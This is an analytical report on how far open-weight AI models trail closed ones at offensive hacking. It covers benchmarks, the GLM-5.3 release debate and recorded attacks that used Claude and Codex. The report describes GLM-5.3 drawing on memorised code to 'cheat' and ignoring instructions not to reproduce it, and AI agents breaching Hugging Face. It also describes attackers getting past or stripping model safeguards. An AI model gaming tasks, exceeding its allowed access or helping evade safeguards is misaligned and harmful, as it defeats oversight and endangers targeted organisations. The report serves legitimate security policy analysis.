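If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points stronger has a 76% chance (odds of about 3.2 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance (10 to 1), and a model 800 points stronger has a 99% chance (100 to 1).

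With this method, CAISI can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. For instance, it could estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on a set of capture-the-flag challenges after running only some of them. But the method assumes that a single number describes hacking ability. In CAISI's own results, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on those challenges (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%), which tests building exploits for Chrome's code engine. No single score can rank the two models correctly on both tests, which supports Fort's claim that hacking ability is jagged.

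CAISI calculates one score for hacking and another for overall capability. On hacking, GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. AISI also found the two models similar on its own set of short tasks, so the result probably doesn't depend on one agency's choice of questions. On overall capability, GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

The overall score draws on 15 benchmarks in fields including hacking, science, mathematics and software engineering. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The scores were closer on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, at 75.3% and 87.1%. Private tests are often a better guide, because a public test's problems may have been in a model's training data. Both of the hacking benchmarks that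 CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 are public, which may have made the model look closer to the frontier on hacking than it was.

The difference between the two scores also helps explain why CAISI and AISI disagree about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier. CAISI's estimate of about eight months is for overall capability, while AISI's estimate of five months is for short hacking tasks. AISI's figure is more relevant to cyber risk. But the two might have disagreed even if both had measured hacking, because the frontier model that DeepSeek V4 Pro is matched to could easily shift from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.

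### Kimi K3

In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service and said it would publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest closed models.

ExploitBench gives a model partial credit for each stage of an exploit it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month, so a difference of two or three points on this test may mean little. The eight-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

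The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach this stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. The two agencies concluded from the complete run that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that a single success doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

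In these results, Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. Judged by the first complete run, it trailed Mythos Preview by three to four months. Its lag on arbitrary code execution could not yet be calculated, because it had not matched the leaders.

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in three sets of tests, described in its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did well on the first set, which consists of limited technical tasks. On the second, which consists of attacks with many stages, it was the first open-weight model to achieve a confirmed success. It had no confirmed successes on the third, which requires finding new flaws in real products. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the closed model GPT-6 Astra found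 several previously unknown flaws on that third set and built a working exploit for a widely used database.

Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over a long attack. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of what it had already achieved and recovering from failed attempts, but the best closed models were better than both.

Catching up also seems to require larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times Lambert's April figure for the largest open-weight models. It therefore needs more hardware to run privately than its predecessors did.

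### How an easy test hides a gap

CAISI's formula shows why the same two models can look nearly equal on one test and far apart on another. If one model is 400 points stronger than the other, its odds of success are ten times as high on every task.

| Difficulty of the task | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
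| Medium | 50% | 91% | 41 points |
| Hard | 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| Very hard | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| Nearly impossible | 0.1% | 1% | 1 point |

The gap in ability between the two models is the same in every row, but the gap in their scores depends on how hard the tasks are. On easy tasks both usually succeed, so their scores are close. The score gap is largest on tasks that the stronger model usually solves and the weaker one usually fails. On even harder tasks both models fail and the score gap disappears, as happened when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on cyber ranges and every model scored zero.

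Long attacks widen a gap in a different way. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 98% of the time and another 90%. They are eight points apart on a test of single steps, but over 32 steps the first finishes 52% of its attempts (0.98³²) and the second 3% (0.90³²). This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real models can retry failed steps. The effect is still consistent with Irregular's observation that closed models are ahead mainly in reliability, and it may partly explain why AISI found a longer lag on its range than on its short tasks.

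Partial credit, like an easy test, can make the gap between models look smaller. In CAISI's results for ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 times as high as GPT-5.5. In the results cited in the penetration tester's essay, which counted only complete takeovers, Mythos succeeded roughly ten times as often. The second comparison is more relevant to an attacker who needs a working exploit.

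A benchmark also stops being useful for measuring lag once the leading model scores close to 100%. Open-weight models can still raise their scores while the leader barely can, so the gap in scores shrinks whether or not they are really catching up. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's results, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A later open-weight model that scored 95% on the original version would look almost equal to GPT-6 Astra, but checking whether it was would require testing it on the rebuilt version.

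### Two tests from late 2026

Two results from the end of the year seem at first to contradict each other.

The first test comes from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report based on an article in WIRED, says that Vals built two simulated company networks. In one scenario, a model had to break in through a public website. In the other, which Mediafax calls the harder one, it had to compromise one company to reach another. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives. The best result was 81%, from GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI gives only to approved users.

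Those percentages are averages over the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian account of the same test. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%). If the two scenarios counted equally, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% to OpenAI's 75%. The eight-point average gap therefore seems to combine a clear lead for the restricted model in the harder scenario with no lead in the easier one.

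An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. For an attacker, the price difference could easily outweigh a small lead in performance. Rayan Krishnan, chief executive of Vals, pointed out that low prices also help companies test their own systems.

The second result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger protection than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* adds that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

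The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

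| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A set-up mistake gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, which made the test somewhat easier. The network had automated protection, but no security staff were watching it. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

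In its announcement, AISI names only OpenAI models and says it expects to test frontier models from other developers in future. Without a score for an open-weight model, the lag cannot be calculated. Kimi K3 would probably have failed, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The Vals and AISI results are compatible. An open-weight model now does nearly as well as a restricted one on networks that several models can attack with some success, while Zero Energy shows that the newest closed models can do something a slightly older closed model could not do at all. Which result matters more depends on the target. A small company with unpatched software and nobody watching its network resembles the easier tests, so a lead that disappears on those tests gives it little reassurance. The gap on the hardest tests matters much more for a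 bank or a defence contractor with a well-protected network.

### From test scores to real attackers

AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. That is the right way to compare capability, but most attackers can't use the models without safeguards. If the filters and monitoring on the public versions work well, the best open-weight model may be the most capable one attackers can use, even though it trails by several months in the tests. If the safeguards work badly, attackers can already use much of the frontier models' capability, and the next open-weight release adds less to what they can do.

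GLM-5.2's safeguards offer little protection. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

The lack of active defenders probably distorts the comparison in the other direction. On a live network, any of Kimi K3's nine unfinished runs might have raised an alarm, while defenders would have fewer chances to notice a model that finishes nearly every time. The practical gap between open-weight and closed models may therefore be larger against organisations that monitor their networks than it was on the range.

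A lag also describes only the past. In July, it showed that open-weight models had reached the previous winter's frontier, but not when they would reach that spring's. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Those jumps might have needed more computing power or better training methods than open-weight developers had.

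Haigh has nevertheless used the lag to make a forecast. According to Help Net Security, he cited AISI's reporting that the lag is four to six months and concluded that open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra at hacking would probably arrive during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would put their arrival between January and March 2027. His wording allows for a much longer delay, which is sensible when the estimate comes from so few models.

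Mythos Preview allows an earlier check of this kind of forecast. AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from April 7, implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by about four months.

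## GLM-5.3: an open-weight release near the level of Mythos Preview

If GLM-5.3 trails the leading US systems by four months, then in August 2026 it was about as capable as the best closed models of April, including Mythos Preview. Anyone can now download a model that may hack about as well as the one Anthropic withheld from the public, so the release gives a first measurement of how long the restriction kept that ability from most attackers.

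### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The two models have the same base, and according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The company wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected".

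Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But the model's ability to exploit those flaws improved more than expected, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

How Z.ai improved the model matters for forecasts. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps closed models made in April, and Kimi K3 had made it seem that they would need to be much larger to do so. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3, but beat it on all three hacking tests that Z.ai reported.

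| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits, with partial credit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed within six hours) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but chance alone could explain its 0.7-point lead over the second-placed Anthropic model. The lead is about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran each task once, and a single run of that size has a standard error of about 0.9 points. It is also unclear whether the Anthropic model was Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The model card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the same scores for Mythos 5. If the scores are from Fable 5, the public version, its safeguards may have lowered them.

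CyberGym uses known flaws, and a model passes by making the faulty program crash. Finding a new flaw that an attacker could use requires more than causing a crash. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the paper introducing CyberGym reports 759 crashes but only 9 zero-days confirmed by human review, or about 84 crashes per confirmed zero-day.

The exploitation results are a better indication of risk. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, but about half as many as Fable 5 and fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so the six hours listed in the table are not actual elapsed time.

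Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, just behind the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's score was plausible even before anyone outside the company had tested the model, because CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, only three points below Z.ai's own figure for that model.

The company also said that its models, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, of which 53 were public at the time (My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*). Axios described more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high severity, but My Big Plunge described 1,097 as medium to high. As with Anthropic's claims in April, outsiders could check very few of the findings, and the totals don't separate what the models found from what the security teams contributed.

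### The two-week delay and the licence

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but customers could use the model from the first day through Z.ai's own coding products and service. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was a public closed model with a restricted tier, much like the arrangement Anthropic had made for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

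Z.ai published the weights on August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had come out the day before with 320 billion parameters. Cornelißen thought outsiders could not judge what the two weeks of safety work had achieved. He found it more newsworthy that Z.ai, which is known for fast releases, had postponed one because of the model's hacking ability.

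GLM-5.3's licence lets people use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the model. It differs in one condition from the permissive MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.3-Flash. A company that sells access to models as a service must pass a security review before any commercial use of GLM-5.3 if it and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* warns against treating the licence as fully open source.

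This condition probably prevents little misuse. It applies only to the largest cloud companies, so a smaller host can rent the model to anyone without a review. Criminals can ignore the licence. The review might lead a few big hosts to add safeguards, though it also gives Z.ai some leverage over companies that would otherwise profit from its work for free.

The model spread quickly. Its Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month. One person or automated system can download the files many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

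### A head start of 143 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 143 days later.

This falls within the range that AISI's estimated lag implied. It is shorter than Anthropic forecast in June, when it said many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast may still turn out right, since GLM-5.3 is the work of only one company, but one company can end a head start by publishing its model's weights.

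Most defenders had less than 143 days. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing on June 2 had at most 87 days, and the professionals who could first apply in October had none.

However, the head start may not have ended completely on August 28. Glasswing participants had the stronger version of Mythos Preview, so if GLM-5.3 matches only the early version, they kept an advantage on the hardest exploits for longer.

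The head start ended before most of the flaws were patched, at least in open-source software. Even by November 2, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported. In April, Chmura (2026) wrote in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that he expected attackers to exploit more flaws that were known but still unpatched. A capable open-weight model is well suited to exploiting such flaws.

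### Anthropic's tests

A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They worked in isolated environments and did not attack live systems.

In the first test, ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If each attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result is therefore consistent with the two models being equal or with Mythos Preview having a moderate lead.

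The penetration tester's essay cited earlier results in which Mythos took over the system on 16 to 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws, far more than the 14% in Anthropic's test. Both figures can be right if the earlier results counted a flaw as solved after any successful attempt. But Anthropic may also have given the models less time or weaker tools in its test. Such limits could make two models look closer than they are, because the stronger one has less chance to use its advantage.

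In the second test, which was Anthropic's own, models had to take full control of the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Out of 100 randomly selected tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four and Mythos Preview on six. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference between four and six successes is far too small to rank the two models, and even the difference between four and none could be luck. Z.ai's ExploitGym figures, which cover 869 tasks, are better evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on its predecessor.

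Anthropic also had researchers work with the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. This took a day of work by the model and less than an hour of human attention. In another session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it turned them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

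These are individual successes, so they give no success rate. Researchers who knew what to ask for ran the sessions, and a beginner might have got nowhere. Still, the second session is worrying for organisations that patch once a month, because it involved flaws that were already public. A cost of $20 would be negligible to an attacker with many unpatched targets.

GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attempts did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product in that comparison. Anyone who has GLM-5.3's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply, as several developers did within days. Z.ai can't repair copies people have already downloaded, and this lasting difference doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests.

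### What CAISI and Irregular found

CAISI published its assessment on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and put it about four months behind the US frontier on its combined hacking score. The US models in the comparison included some that only vetted users can access. Anthropic said its own findings broadly matched.

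CAISI had placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was also about four months old at the time. The lag therefore stayed the same even though closed models made an unusually large jump in between, so Z.ai's progress over the summer must have been unusually fast too.

Irregular's result, published in October, looks much less impressive. The company used CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios described in its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model has to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

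GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in an earlier assessment, according to The Straits Times, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions a result of 12 out of 12 in a separate evaluation of leading closed models. The tests were not identical, so 23% and 90% can't be compared directly. But the gap is too large to be luck, and test difficulty could explain all of it only if Astra's scenarios were much easier.

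Irregular also found a problem that affects other tests. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on code it had memorised in training in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original code can presumably spot what has changed, which is much easier than recognising a flaw from scratch. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though researchers had told it not to.

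Comparing code with a remembered version doesn't help an attacker find unknown flaws, because the remembered version contains them too. High scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in real software. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily change how the models rank.

### Which restricted model is the comparison?

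| Tester | Type of test | Closed models used for comparison | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Exploits for single programs | Mythos Preview (April) | Nearly level |
| CAISI | Combined score from several hacking tests | Leading US models, some of them restricted | About four months behind |
| Irregular | Attacks with many stages | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Far behind |

The first two results are nearly the same finding. GLM-5.3 was announced in mid-August, four months and a week after Mythos Preview. A model that was four months behind at that point should be about as good as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 was.

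Irregular's result also fits, because closed models had kept improving. The gap existed before GPT-6 Astra appeared. By Z.ai's own figures, Fable 5, released in June, completed almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, is easy to misread because "Mythos" could refer to either of two models. GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview, not to Mythos 5, a stronger model that remained restricted.

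The date may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic tested exploits for single programs while Irregular tested long attacks, where open-weight models have usually trailed by more. Irregular first saw the same kind of progress among closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so GLM-5.3 may be closer to eight months behind than four on long attacks. Mythos Preview's score on the same 13 scenarios would help separate the effect of the date from the effect of the task.

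How much the release changed for attackers depends on how GLM-5.3 compares with what they could use before, and by that measure its similarity to Mythos Preview is alarming. For deciding whether the newest models are still worth restricting, the relevant comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which can apparently do a good deal that GLM-5.3 can't.

### The dispute over publishing the weights

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues later wrote that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors.

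The marginal-risk test supports them on capability. Attackers could already download Kimi K3, but by Z.ai's figures it completed 70 ExploitGym tasks while GLM-5.3 completed 130, a large increase from one release. Test scores can't show whether attacks also increased.

GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had earlier suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to reach the highest stage of any exploit on the same benchmark. That was a fair point about Kimi K3, but it tells us little about a stronger model such as GLM-5.3.

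#### Z.ai's case and the defenders left outside

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It argued that if the world's software is open to attack, it "must also have an open shield". The company offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model. It also acknowledged that it would lose control over how people changed and used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Part of this case doesn't require publishing the weights. Z.ai could have scanned open-source projects and given security teams access while keeping the weights to itself, as it did for two weeks. Publishing the weights gives users independence, because a company can examine confidential code without sending it to anyone, and no government or developer can take the model away, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June.

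Defenders can also use open-weight models for work that a closed model's filters would block. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own software. Hugging Face had a similar problem during its breach and turned to GLM-5.2. An argument against release is incomplete if it ignores these advantages for defenders outside the closed programmes.

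But the model helps defenders most if they have the staff and hardware to use it. A small hospital has neither, yet it still faces attackers who have the model.

#### The cost of hardware

GLM-5.3's unmodified files take up 1,508 gigabytes. People can compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which reduces its quality somewhat. The smallest version that Cornelißen lists is 217 gigabytes, and he expects it to be noticeably worse. A mid-sized version of 467 gigabytes would just fit on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. In Lawfare, Uren advised preparing for a Mythos 5-level model on every desk. GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos 5 and the desktop is expensive, but his prediction looks less far-fetched now than when it was published.

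Cornelißen argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. He is right about the money, but the $20 account comes with filters, and the provider can close it. He concedes that nobody can lock users out of a model they host themselves.

The hardware requirement also stops fewer attackers than you would expect from the file sizes, because an attacker can rent the model or use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which built the $20 exploit in Anthropic's trial. Any remaining barrier also applies to small defenders.

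#### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai for customers, so it benefits from a study that finds a cheaper rival dangerous and Claude's safeguards sound. The study also makes the restriction of Mythos Preview look wise. OpenAI has much the same interest, and Brockman's warning came weeks after his own company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The findings on capability are still credible, mainly because they don't depend on Anthropic. CAISI reached a similar conclusion first, and Z.ai's own scores support it. CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own reasons to worry about Chinese models. Z.ai had a reason to make its model look good, but no reason to exaggerate a danger that delayed its release. To publish its findings, Anthropic also had to admit that a free model nearly matches one it had priced at $125 per million output tokens.

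The claim that GLM-5.3 helps attackers more than defenders has much weaker support. Anthropic itself says the model can help people protect their systems, and none of Anthropic's tests measured how many flaws defenders fix with GLM-5.3 or how many attacks they prevent.

#### Would a longer delay have helped?

Of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software, 97 were known to be patched by May 22 and 629 by November 2, an average of just over three a day. At that rate, maintainers could have patched roughly 45 flaws during Z.ai's two-week delay. Another three months would have allowed almost 300 more, out of a backlog of several thousand.

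These figures leave out companies that repair their own products. Those companies probably work much faster, so a longer delay would have helped more than the figures indicate. But the backlog grew during those months, so a delay alone would not have brought it under control.

A delay can also give others time to test the model before an irreversible release. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay. CAISI's assessment appeared 20 days after the weights did and Anthropic's appeared after 32, both too late to affect the release. Anthropic wants governments to test GLM-5.3's successors independently. For that testing to influence the next release, Z.ai or the Chinese government would have to agree to wait for the results, since no American agency can make a Chinese developer hold back its weights. Lian Jye Su, an Omdia analyst quoted in The Straits Times,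 expects China's leading AI companies to introduce corrective measures.

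## Recorded attacks and the models the attackers used

Tests of GLM-5.3 indicate what attackers could do with it. Evidence of what attackers have actually used comes from threat reports by AI developers and security companies, and from logs that attackers left behind by mistake. In most of the well-documented cases they used Claude or another public closed model. (The breach of Hugging Face is a different kind of event, because no malicious user directed the agents.)

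### An unskilled attacker and 14 companies

The hacker in Uren's account is unusually well documented because researchers obtained the logs of his sessions. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, reports that he had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was attacking other targets from it. The friend copied his working folder before cleaning the server. The folder held logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that let a model run commands on a computer.

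He did nearly all of the hacking with Claude Opus 4.5 and used GPT-5.2-Codex only a little. His instructions were often vague. The model worked out which of a target's services might be vulnerable, wrote the exploits, checked that they had worked and collected the data. He broke into at least 14 companies this way.

The safeguards seldom intervened, and the attacker usually got past them when they did. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex recorded one, or about one flag per hundred sessions. The rate during the attacks may have been slightly higher, because the folder also held older sessions by a programmer whose copy of Claude he had stolen. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that the models raised most of the flags after he had broken in, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The logs don't show that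 he earned anything.

Stolen copies of users' Claude set-ups weaken account bans, one of a closed model's main protections. The programmer's machine was compromised on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later the attacker had its whole Claude set-up on a server he controlled. His folder contained other stolen copies. If Anthropic had banned the account he was using, it would have locked out the programmer, and the attacker could have tried the next copy. Anthropic may have noticed something by other means, but logs on a hacked server wouldn't show that.

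Evidence from RAND also suggests that coding agents help beginners. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that novices found very difficult even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. According to the report, people with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code.

But the attacker's skill still matters. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of AI logs recovered from many attackers, found that novices could build malicious tools but struggled to improve or repair them. Experts built far more effective tools. One operator of moderate skill listed 9,180 machines to attack, and his files contained data from 54 targets.

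OALABS Research thinks the OALABS attacker could probably do the same work with a less restrictive open-weight model such as Kimi. Uren says that Qwen 3.6, running on the attacker's own computer, would now give him the same level of automation. They may be right about what these models can do, but the attacker had little reason to switch, since Claude was working well and he was using someone else's copy.

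### The espionage campaign of September 2025

A much better organised group used Claude the year before. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 13, 2025) says that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the attacks succeeded. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven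 Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and added detection tools.

Anthropic could discover the campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service, but the discovery came too late to prevent the successful break-ins.

AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because Anthropic's account had received limited independent validation. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because the story embarrasses a company that advertises its safeguards but also makes its model look powerful.

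The 80 to 90% figure describes how much of the work the model did, which is a poor guide to how much it contributed to the outcome. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But choosing the right target may take very little time and still decide whether an operation is worth anything. Anthropic made a similar point in a later report, writing that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

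### Later attacks with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are closed models available to the public.

| Anthropic's label | Who it was | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
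| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations | Got inside at least 14 |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | No total given | Took data on roughly 200 organisations through a single supplier |
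| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | Stole an AI vendor's access keys but never reached the pre-release Claude model it wanted |

Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse. In July, Microsoft published a report on how GTG-20006 delivered its malicious software. The report gives some support to Anthropic's account of the attacks in the first case, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

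Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that restriction and the newer safeguards worked, because few people had access to Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

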